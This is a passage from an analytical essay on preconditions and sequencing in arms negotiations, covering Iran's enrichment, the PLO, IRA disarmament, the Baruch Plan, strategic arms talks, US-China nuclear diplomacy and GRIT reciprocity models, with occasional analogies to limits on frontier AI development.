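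Rice was also speaking to other governments. Some had argued that Iran might respond if the United States took part, and she called the offer "the last excuse in some sense". She hoped it would help bring about action, either in negotiations or in the UN Security Council. The condition helped bring about action in the Council, which made suspension mandatory that July and passed five more resolutions on Iran by 2010.

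The Bush administration began to loosen the condition in July 2008, when it sent the diplomat William Burns to Geneva to receive Iran's answer to an offer that still required a halt, according to The Washington Times (2013). The meeting produced nothing. NIAC (2009), an Iranian-American advocacy group, observed that neither side was setting preconditions by the time of the Geneva talks in 2009.

American and Iranian officials still disagreed over enrichment when they met secretly in Oman in July 2012. ThePrint reports that the meeting failed because the Iranians insisted on a right to enrich, while the Americans argued that Iran could import its fuel. More senior officials met there in March 2013, according to Al-Monitor's *Salehi interview conveys new details of secret backchannel* (2015). Hassan Rouhani, who won Iran's presidency that June on a promise of engagement, learned of the channel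 only after his election, according to the former foreign minister who told him, quoted in another Al-Monitor article (2015). The change of president therefore cannot explain why the channel opened, though it may have helped the talks succeed. The Obama administration had pursued a policy of "zero enrichment", but it eventually accepted limited enrichment under strict inspection, the Stimson Center's *Diplomacy or Conflict* notes.

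The interim deal of 24 November 2013 gave Iran about $7 billion in sanctions relief in return for curbs on enrichment, according to MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013). For six months, Iran would stop enriching above 5 percent and add no centrifuges, but could keep enriching below that level. This partial freeze was the talks' first result, seven and a half years after Washington had demanded a full freeze as a precondition for negotiating.

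| Date | Terms for talks | Centrifuges enriching | Centrifuges installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | Full halt first | 164 | 164, with more under construction |
| November 2009 | No precondition | 3,936 | 8,692 |
| November 2013 | Partial freeze agreed in talks | about 10,000 | 19,138 |

The 2009 figures cover Natanz, the main enrichment plant, and come from Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran* (2009). The 2013 figures also cover a second plant at Fordow. The installed total adds up the counts in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013), and the number in operation comes from the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*.

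The precondition was not to blame for the whole increase. The number of operating centrifuges more than doubled after the demand was dropped, and growth nearly stopped only in the months before the interim deal. Washington also used the delay to build up sanctions, without which Iran might never have accepted limits. Still, the final agreement of July 2015 let Iran run about 5,000 centrifuges, roughly thirty times the cap its leader had reportedly been ready to accept ten years earlier. The United States left that agreement in Trump's first term, while Iran was still complying with it.

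### The PLO: thirteen years for a few sentences

In September 1975 the United States promised Israel that it would not recognise or negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) until the PLO recognised Israel's right to exist and accepted UN Security Council Resolutions 242 and 338. Resolution 242 calls for Israeli withdrawal from territory occupied in the 1967 war and for peace between the states of the region. Resolution 338 calls for negotiations to carry out Resolution 242. Congress later wrote the conditions into law and added a requirement that the PLO renounce terrorism.

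The PLO objected that Resolution 242 mentioned the Palestinians only as a refugee problem. It held out until November 1988, when its parliament in exile accepted both resolutions as the basis for a peace conference. Washington found the wording ambiguous. Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, tried again before the UN General Assembly on 13 December, but American officials were still not satisfied. The next day he told a press conference in Geneva that the PLO renounced terrorism and accepted Israel's right to exist in peace and security. Within hours Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would open a dialogue, 13 years and three months after the original promise. The quick response suggests that, by then at least, the Americans were not using the conditions as an excuse to avoid talks.

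The PLO could meet these preconditions because they required only statements. What Arafat said in Geneva did not settle the borders, the future of Jerusalem or the refugees' claims, and the PLO did not exchange formal letters of recognition with Israel until 1993. He was also in a stronger position than before, because a Palestinian uprising had been under way for a year and Jordan had given up its claim to the West Bank in July. He therefore had less reason to fear that a concession would look like surrender. Delay was also hurting the Palestinians, as the number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank had grown from a few thousand to tens of thousands since 1975.

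The dialogue lasted only 18 months and achieved little. In May 1990 a PLO faction attempted a seaborne attack on Israeli beaches, Arafat would not discipline its leader, and President George H. W. Bush suspended the talks in June. Arafat's renunciation of terrorism on behalf of the PLO had been enough to open the dialogue, but continuing it required every faction to comply, which he could not, or would not, enforce.

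### Northern Ireland: two conditions for the same party

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) and the loyalist paramilitaries who opposed it declared ceasefires in 1994. Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, could take part in talks only if the IRA stopped fighting, and Malhotra regards this precondition as one that worked. But in early 1995 the British government also required paramilitaries to start giving up their weapons before all-party negotiations could begin.

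By the end of that year London and Dublin were stuck, and they asked a former US senator, a Canadian general and a former Finnish prime minister for advice. Mitchell, de Chastelain and Holkeri (1996) set out what each side had told them in *Report of the International Body on Northern Ireland*. Those who wanted disarmament before talks said that nothing else would show so clearly that the violence was over. Their opponents said that nobody had asked for it before the ceasefires, that there would have been no ceasefires if anyone had, and that the demand was "merely a tactic to delay or deny" negotiations.

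The three men thought that both sides had reasonable concerns. But they concluded that the paramilitaries would not disarm before talks, because the parties close to the paramilitaries on both sides all said so and most other witnesses agreed, including many who wanted disarmament first.

Mitchell and colleagues looked at the fear behind the demand, without defending or rejecting the demand itself. The fear was that armed groups would use or threaten force to get their way in the negotiations. They proposed that every participant commit to six principles, which included renouncing force during the talks, accepting total disarmament verified by an independent commission, and abiding by whatever the parties agreed. They also suggested that some disarmament take place during the negotiations, when small mutual steps could build trust as the political talks advanced. They wrote that the disarmament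 process "should suggest neither victory nor defeat", and they would let groups destroy their own weapons if the commission could verify it.

The impasse continued after the report. John Major's government called for elections before talks. On 9 February 1996, 18 days after the report's date, the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London. Talks opened that June without Sinn Féin. Disarmament was now on the agenda, and the participants began debating it in mid-October, according to the draft conclusions in *Text of Document on Decommissioning*. The Irish Times' *Both governments to back Mitchell Report* describes a plan by the British and Irish governments for an independent commission and two sub-committees, one for weapons and one for confidence-building. The IRA restored its ceasefire in July 1997. Sinn Féin accepted the six principles and joined the talks in September, and the parties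 reached the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998.

The IRA gave up no weapons during those negotiations. It began disarming in October 2001 and finished in 2005, and in the meantime quarrels over its arsenal repeatedly brought down the new power-sharing government. Moving the condition into the talks brought Sinn Féin into the negotiations, but it also put off the dispute until after the agreement, which left unionists in particular waiting for the IRA to disarm.

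### What separates the cases

| Demand | Reply | Time elapsed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran stops enrichment | Willing to talk, but no halt first | 7½ years, to the interim deal | US drops the demand; talks produce a partial freeze |
| PLO accepts Israel's right to exist and two UN resolutions, later also renounces terrorism | Refuses, then complies | 13¼ years | An 18-month dialogue |
| IRA starts to disarm | Refuses before talks | About 2½ years, to Sinn Féin's entry | Moved into the talks; disarmament starts in 2001 |

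The demand on Iran required the largest concession. Whether and how much Iran could enrich uranium was the main subject of the proposed negotiations, so a full halt would have given the other side the outcome it wanted, at least temporarily. Similarly, the IRA expected to trade disarmament for a settlement. The PLO gave up less, since most of what it wanted to negotiate was still open after Arafat had spoken.

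A concession also seems easier to accept if it can be reversed. The best evidence comes from Northern Ireland, where the same organisation faced two demands within a few years. The IRA accepted a ceasefire, which it could end and did end, but refused to hand over weapons that it could not get back. Iran's case is harder to classify. It could restart its centrifuges, as it had restarted conversion in 2005, but it could not recover the time lost during a suspension. The six powers wanted the suspension to last as long as the negotiations did, so they could have prolonged it by talking slowly. The freeze of 2013 had a time limit, which made it much easier to accept.

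Delay hurt the United States over Iran, at least judging by the number of centrifuges Iran installed. It also hurt the PLO, because Israel, which Washington's condition protected, was building settlements in the West Bank. In Northern Ireland delay helped nobody much, since a ceasefire without talks was fragile. A government that sets a precondition should expect to wait and should consider what its adversary will do in the meantime.

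These three cases cannot establish a rule, because they were chosen for being well known and their outcomes were already known. Almost any three-part explanation could fit them, and they differed in many other ways. Iran faced heavy sanctions by 2013, the PLO had an uprising behind it, and Britain had a new prime minister when Sinn Féin joined the talks. A demand can also pass both of Malhotra's tests without leading to peace, as in Sri Lanka, where the government won the war militarily. Still, as a rough guide, the comparison should worry anyone who wants China to pause frontier training before discussing limits on it. That demand resembles the one made of Iran in 2006 because it asks for the main concession in advance and China could not recover the lost months of development.

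### Rewarding bad conduct

Supporters of preconditions fear that if a government agrees to talk while its adversary continues the conduct it objects to, the adversary and other states may conclude that defiance works. In *NBC's Nightly News Interview with U.S. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice*, the interviewer asked why Washington was making concessions after Iran had "thumbed its nose" at it for months. Rice answered that these were incentives, which Iran would receive only if it suspended enrichment. The Bush administration might not have been able to offer talks at all without that condition, so dropping it in 2006 may not have been a real option.

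A state can also use talks as cover while it continues the work in dispute. Kerr reports that Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, accused the Iranians in August 2006 of stalling so that they could continue their nuclear research. This is a serious argument for demanding a freeze first in any race where the rivals' positions change quickly. But refusing to talk did not stop the research either. If an adversary will keep building whether or not there are talks, a government loses little by talking, provided that it does not relax its pressure in return for a meeting.

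The argument is stronger when the other state has broken earlier promises. Henry Kissinger called North Korea's compliance with agreements it had already signed "the minimum precondition" for new talks. Malhotra replies that negotiators could just as easily discuss compliance during the talks, and that North Korea's leaders, with a succession approaching, might have been unable to agree in advance without looking weak at home. He may be right about the politics, but another promise from North Korea would hardly reassure those who already doubted its promises. They would reasonably want to see some compliance before making any concession, if not before the first meeting.

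## When the state that is ahead invites the state that is behind

Requiring a freeze before talks is hardest on the state that is behind, because it has to stop before it has caught up. Dropping that precondition only postpones the difficulty until the talks turn to limits. The state that is behind fears that a limit signed now will make its inferior position permanent, and that inspectors will find out how far behind it is. The state that is ahead fears giving up an advantage it may never regain.

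### What each side stands to lose

Suppose the leader has 1,000 missiles and the follower has 400, and the leader proposes that both stop building. The gap would then stay at 600. If both governments expect the race to narrow the gap to 400, signing leaves the follower 200 missiles further behind than racing would. It will sign only if avoiding the expense and danger of the race is worth at least that much to it. If both expect the gap to widen to 700, the leader gives up 100 missiles of its expected lead by signing, so avoiding the race has to be worth at least that much to the leader.

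A freeze is hardest to agree on when both governments are confident of gaining ground. If the gap is 600 missiles, and the follower expects it to shrink to 400 while the leader expects it to grow to 800, each thinks a freeze would leave it 200 missiles worse off. If each fears losing ground, a freeze suits them both.

The two states could also agree on other limits:

| Terms | Leader | Follower | Gap |
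|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Both cut by half | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Same ceiling, at the leader's level | 1,000 | up to 1,000 | closes if the follower builds |
| Same ceiling, at the follower's level | 400 | 400 | none |

Halving both forces would still leave the leader with five missiles for every two of the follower's, even though it sounds fair. A common ceiling of 1,000 would let the leader keep all its missiles, but it would have to let the follower catch up. In AI, an immediate pause would resemble the freeze. A ceiling on the computing power used to train a single model, set at the level of the largest American training run, would be closer to the common ceiling, because Chinese companies could still work up to it if they could get the chips.

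Inspection is also usually worse for the follower. Inspectors who count its missiles learn how few it has and where they are. A follower that has exaggerated its arsenal can no longer do so, and one that relies on hiding its missiles loses some of its protection.

The leader worries more about the order of the steps. It can rebuild weapons it has dismantled, but it cannot take back knowledge it has shared, and it will have lost time if the follower kept building in secret. So it wants working controls before it gives anything up. How much these risks should matter to it depends on how long its lead would have lasted anyway. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, thought the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its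 first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. A leader that expects to lose its advantage that soon has good reason to trade it while the follower will still give something for it.

### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply

The United States tried to make such a trade in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the country, presented a plan to the twelve members of the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and would license and inspect the rest. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out roughly this order:

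1. The states adopt a charter that fixes the stages of the plan.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. The United States discloses more of what it knows once the treaty is ratified, and hands over control of its own atomic activities as each stage requires.
4. Once the controls work and punishments are in place, states stop making bombs and dispose of those they have, and the authority receives the remaining know-how.

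The United States could therefore go on making bombs until the last step. Baruch said that a country would need "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman had refused any agreement to eliminate American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, see a "hidden U.S. veto" in this order. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information about its resources before the United States gave up much, so Washington could have abandoned the process partway with little loss. Baruch also wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment for violations. He argued that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for long debates.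 Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value either, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

An earlier American report, largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants, had dealt more directly with the fears of the state that was behind. It proposed spreading the authority's reactors and other plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be left without any if the system collapsed. Baruch kept the plan to spread the plants around the world but added the harsher terms on punishment.

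Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a draft convention. According to a press report of the time, *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, the draft would have required states to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six.

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey and controls | Ban on making and using bombs |
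| American bombs | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each state's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Removed for atomic violations | Kept |

Gromyko's ban was the same for everyone on paper, but only the United States had bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union, which was secretly working on a bomb, would have had to promise to stop, but no one could have checked whether it did. Baruch's sequence had the opposite defect, since Moscow would have opened its territory to surveyors while the United States still had its arsenal. Each government put the other's main concession first, which a government can also do deliberately to get its proposal refused.

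The Soviet position shifted that autumn. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of 12 October in which Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. A December telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946) shows that the American side accepted a ban as "an essential part" of any control system but argued that a ban alone could not guarantee peaceful use. By the end of the year, both governments publicly favoured a ban and inspection, but they still disagreed about which should come first and about the veto.

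On 30 December the Commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko again objected to the loss of the veto. Gromyko could still block the plan in the Security Council. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

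Historians still argue over whether either government meant its offer to be accepted. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda, while Moscow wanted bad publicity for the United States and information about the American programme. They cite one historian who thinks Baruch designed his plan as an obvious ploy. Others believe he wanted to protect the United States if the plan failed, or simply to look like its author. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

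Gromyko's recollection suggests that reordering the steps would not have saved the plan, but he gave it very late and had a reputation to protect. It also does not show what Stalin would have done if Truman had offered to disarm early, which Truman never did. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a state that is behind would respond to a sincere invitation, and better evidence of how easily a government can present a one-sided order of steps as a generous offer.

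### Strategic arms talks and the approach of parity

Twenty years later the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads but far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. In the middle of 1966 American officials counted roughly 250 Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the American total levelled off at 1,054 the following year. When President Johnson wrote to Kosygin in January 1967, a freeze on these missiles would have left Moscow well behind. Moscow agreed to talks in the summer of 1968, and by that September American officials counted about 900 Soviet launchers.

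These numbers fit the idea that a follower will discuss limits once it has nearly caught up. But part of the delay came from missile defence, in which the Soviet Union had a head start. It had begun to build a system around Moscow, and Johnson particularly wanted to limit such systems. At Glassboro in June 1967, Kosygin defended them as a way of saving lives and would not single them out for limits.

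Other things changed in 1968 too. On 24 June the US Senate voted to fund an American missile defence system, and the system's supporters later credited that vote with persuading Moscow to negotiate. But Kosygin had sent his first encouraging reply a few days earlier, although he could have expected the vote. Johnson's deadline, the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, may also have helped. Because these events came so close together, nobody can say how much of the change was due to parity.

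The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August also led Johnson to call off a visit to the Soviet Union that the two governments were about to announce. Richard Nixon, who succeeded him in January 1969, took months to review American policy and wanted progress on other disputes too, an early case of linkage. By the time the delegations met in Helsinki that November, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based launchers as the United States. Washington had a sound political reason to postpone the talks after the invasion, but the delay helped the Soviet Union because the United States then had to negotiate from a smaller lead.

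The 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based launchers against 1,054 American ones. The United States could accept this because it was ahead in bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Each government could tell its critics that it was still ahead in something that mattered, which would have been much harder in a race with only one measure of success.

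The Soviet Union had also accepted some agreements while it was far behind. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, it agreed to a hotline with Washington and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Neither agreement limited the size of its arsenal, and it could still test new warheads underground.

### The invitations to China

In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join the United States and Russia in talks on a new nuclear arms treaty. China had a stockpile of about 200 warheads, and the United States had about 3,800. Chinese officials stayed away from a meeting in Vienna that June, and the American envoy publicised a photograph of the empty seats behind Chinese flags. In July Fu Cong, the head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join the talks the next day if the United States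 was ready to reduce its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

Reaching that level would have meant cutting the American stockpile by about 95 percent. The condition was really a refusal, since Fu did not expect the United States to meet it, but he had also identified problems with the invitation from the follower's point of view. China could not tell what limit it was being asked to accept, and any limit near existing levels would have written its inferiority into a treaty.

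When US and Chinese officials met in November 2023, the Biden administration proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and avoid dangerous encounters in space. These were modest measures, and none would have capped China's arsenal. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that, according to US officials, China had given no "substantive response" by May 2024 and had declined a second meeting. China had its own proposal, on not being the first to use nuclear weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, the senior State Department arms control official, said it would have to go through the US government's internal process and wondered how it was compatible with China's buildup.

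On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced it was suspending discussions on another round, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. This was linkage too, and perhaps sincere, since Beijing has objected to those sales for decades. However, China had already turned down a second meeting at least two months before the announcement. Taiwan may have been the reason all along, or it may have been a convenient excuse for a decision Beijing had made on other grounds.

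New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. President Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The day after the treaty lapsed, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said in Geneva that China had taken advantage of American and Russian restraint to expand its own arsenal (Larson and Tandon, *US says new nuclear deal should include China*, 2026). A state that is ahead of two rivals therefore has an extra reason to hesitate, because a limit agreed with one may help the other catch up. Russia answered that Britain and France should join as well, and Britain appeared to dismiss the idea.

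| Date | American offer to China | Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Talks with Russia on a new treaty | Only if Washington comes down to China's level |
| November 2023 | Launch notices, hotline, rules for space | No substantive answer by May 2024; talks suspended in July |
| February 2026 | Three-way talks on new limits | Not "at this stage" |
| November 2026 | Three-way talks on nuclear arms control | A dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation |

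#### Why China says no

Chinese officials mostly cite the size of China's arsenal as the reason for staying out of disarmament talks. In October 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia. She called asking China to join talks at this stage unfair, unreasonable and impossible, and said the countries with huge arsenals had a special responsibility to disarm first, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). Some Chinese scholars have given a reason that concerns inspection more than size. Wu Riqiang, a nuclear strategy scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, has argued that China long relied on its rivals' uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy all its weapons. If that is right, a full count of those weapons would have harmed China even without a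 limit on them.

American critics see a more basic hostility to arms control. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never had an equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he credits with making American and Soviet leaders feel responsible for avoiding catastrophe. He expects Beijing to treat any limit on AI as arms control, and would widen the American lead before negotiating any limits.

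If China refuses to negotiate because its nuclear arsenal is smaller, it should become more willing as the gap closes or as the United States and Russia cut theirs. If Chinese leaders have concluded that the Soviet Union declined partly because it negotiated, they might keep refusing even at parity. China has never been near parity, so its behaviour so far fits both explanations. It also fits a third possibility, that Beijing wants to finish its buildup first and uses the argument about size to gain time.

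How long China would need to match the American nuclear arsenal depends on the measure. *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Larson and Tandon cite an estimate of about 100 new warheads a year. At that rate, China would take about 30 years from 2024 to match an American stockpile of 3,700, but fewer than ten to reach the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy. Trump said in November 2026 that China would catch up within ten years, which is plausible only on the second measure. Waiting for parity, as happened before the strategic arms talks, could therefore take decades.

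#### Shenzhen

There were signs of progress before the leaders met in the autumn of 2026. American officials said they had been talking quietly with China about its arsenal and an alleged nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN reported a Chinese proposal for visits to each other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied making it. In early November Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. The State Department said they had agreed that leaders' talks were important for goals such as denuclearisation, but the Chinese account did not mention the subject, as Vesti.bg's *САЩ и Китай обсъдиха възможна среща на Тръмп, Си и Путин* (2026) noted.

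Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their short declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but does not mention limits or cuts. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin himself said the declaration had no ambitious goals. China had agreed to discuss subjects that would not restrict its buildup. This was still a change from 2023, when it ignored similar subjects. Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

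Xi's published remarks also omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. The omission may mean little, since Mao Ning had repeated the demand only five weeks earlier. Trump told Fox News that morning that he had asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, and that they had said they would if he cut the American arsenal by 2,000.

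Trump's account is second-hand and China has not published any such offer, so the account deserves caution. If it is accurate, China's position has changed considerably since 2020. The United States would go from about 3,700 warheads to 1,700, while China's arsenal would be frozen at about 600. Beijing would be accepting a fixed inferiority, but the American advantage would fall from about six to one to a little under three to one.

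Trump did not take it up. He had said that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, yet in Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* he described giving up half of 4,000 as "hard to do psychologically". By his own account, then, military need did not stop him. A president who made that trade would have to explain to voters and Congress why the country had given up an advantage it had spent decades and a great deal of money building.

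Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed by the summit. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he notes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. According to the Kremlin, Washington and Moscow agreed in February that arms talks should start soon, but by December the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China. Kimball wants all five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would hold China's force below the American and Russian ones, so China has reason to refuse unless the American and Russian cuts are large and reasonably certain.

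### China and the test ban

A state that is behind will sometimes accept limits that favour the state that is ahead. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, although it had carried out only 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. Designers use test data to improve warheads and check that old ones still work, so a ban on further tests favoured the United States, which had far more data.

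China refused to join the partial test ban of 1963, denouncing it as a fraud that protected the nuclear states' monopoly. It had not yet tested a bomb of its own, and did so the following year. By 1996 it was still far behind but had what it most needed. It carried out six tests during the negotiations for a comprehensive test ban, the last on 29 July 1996, and announced a moratorium starting the next day. The tests are widely thought to have helped it finish smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles.

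China also obtained some changes to the terms. It wanted inspections on another country's territory to be hard to order, and the final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve one. It dropped its demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions in return for a possible later review of the question. The rule was the same for every country, and China did not have to accept a lower number of warheads than the United States or declare how many it had. Beijing presented its moratorium partly as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, whose goodwill it had reason to want.

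China's signature binds it less than it would if the treaty were in force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. American officials also accuse China of a secret explosion in June 2020, equivalent to about 10 tons of conventional explosive, which China denies. Such an explosion would have broken the central promise of the treaty and would support McGuire's low opinion of China's record. If the accusation is false, China has kept for thirty years to a limit that leaves it with a small fraction of the American test data.

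The test ban refutes the claim that trailing states never accept limits, though it is a single case and an easier one than a cap on warheads. The closest equivalent in AI would probably be a ban on a kind of system that neither country has built. It would apply equally to both and leave China free to catch up on systems the ban didn't cover. Chinese officials would still want to know that they could build what they needed before the ban took effect, and they might speed up development in the meantime, much as China kept testing until the summer of 1996.

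## First moves that invite a matching step

In 1946 Baruch and Gromyko each proposed a sequence in which the other's government made the largest concessions first. A government can instead take a step of restraint before there is any agreement and hope that its adversary matches it. This avoids a dispute over who goes first, and the adversary can hear the offer without conceding anything. But the adversary may not respond in kind, and it may see the restraint as weakness.

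### Osgood's method

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which set out a method for making such moves. He saw an arms race as a spiral in which each threat provokes another, and thought conciliatory steps could reverse it. He called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly as follows:

1. The government announces a limited step in advance and says that it wants to reduce tension.
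2. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the adversary has promised anything.
3. It invites the adversary to reply with a step of its own choosing.
4. If the adversary replies, the government takes a somewhat bigger step. If there is no reply, it can try another small one or stop, and if the adversary takes advantage, it retaliates to a similar degree.

Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*. The government would keep its main forces throughout and take bigger risks only as the adversary responded.

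### Steps that an exploiter would not take

A small, safe step is weak evidence that a state wants mutual restraint, because a state that wants to exploit its adversary's restraint could take the same step, wait for the adversary to relax, and then race ahead. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A step is therefore persuasive if a state that wants mutual restraint would take it and a state that wants to exploit restraint would not.

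In an example with invented numbers, a state thinks there is a 0.4 chance that its adversary will match its step. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state that really wants it and 3 to an exploiter. The expected benefit of taking the step is therefore 4 for the first state and 1.2 for the exploiter, before subtracting what each gives up by taking it.

| Cost of the step | Wants mutual restraint | Exploiter |
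|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3, takes it | +0.2, takes it |
| 2 | +2, takes it | −0.8, refuses |
| 5 | −1, refuses | −3.8, refuses |

Any step that requires a sacrifice of between 1.2 and 4 distinguishes a sincere state from an insincere one. The adversary learns nothing from a smaller sacrifice, because both would make it, and even a sincere state would refuse a larger one.

An adversary that is quick to reciprocate makes this harder. If the chance of a matching step rises to 0.8, the exploiter can expect to gain 2.4, more than the 2 it loses by taking the step, so it will take it. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* similarly finds, in a more general model, that rewarding every cooperative act increases cooperation in the short run but gives hostile states a reason to fake it, so their behaviour reveals less.

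Kydd's full model has two rounds. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give it these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | Wants mutual restraint | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races, the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back, the other races | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by a factor α, so a small α means that little is at stake at the start. Trust, t, is the chance that the other state wants mutual restraint. If sincere states hold back in the first round and exploiters race, an exploiter that fakes restraint gives up α, whichever kind of state it faces. In return it has a chance t of gaining 2 in the second round, by racing while the other state holds back. It will therefore fake restraint if 2t is greater than α. A sincere state gains α by holding back if the other is sincere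 too and loses α if it is not, and it also has a chance t of gaining 2 later. When trust is below one half, the first round separates the two kinds of state if

2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

With trust at one-third, the first round has to be worth between two-thirds of the value of the second round and twice its value. With trust at one-tenth, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second round's value. Kydd has argued that sincere states can always find a suitable step, however much they distrust each other. That is true on these payoffs, but very distrustful states have to judge the size of the step almost exactly, and governments can seldom measure what a concession is worth to the other side.

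### Evidence from the laboratory

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested GRIT with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. His subjects played 30 rounds against an opponent whose strategy the experimenters had set beforehand.

In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) paired each of 32 groups and 32 individuals with one of four opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated somewhat when a subject exploited it. Another made deceitful announcements, a third silently copied the subject's last move (tit-for-tat), and the fourth cooperated half the time. Groups and individuals both cooperated most with GRIT. GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end of the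 last ten rounds, in which all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing it.

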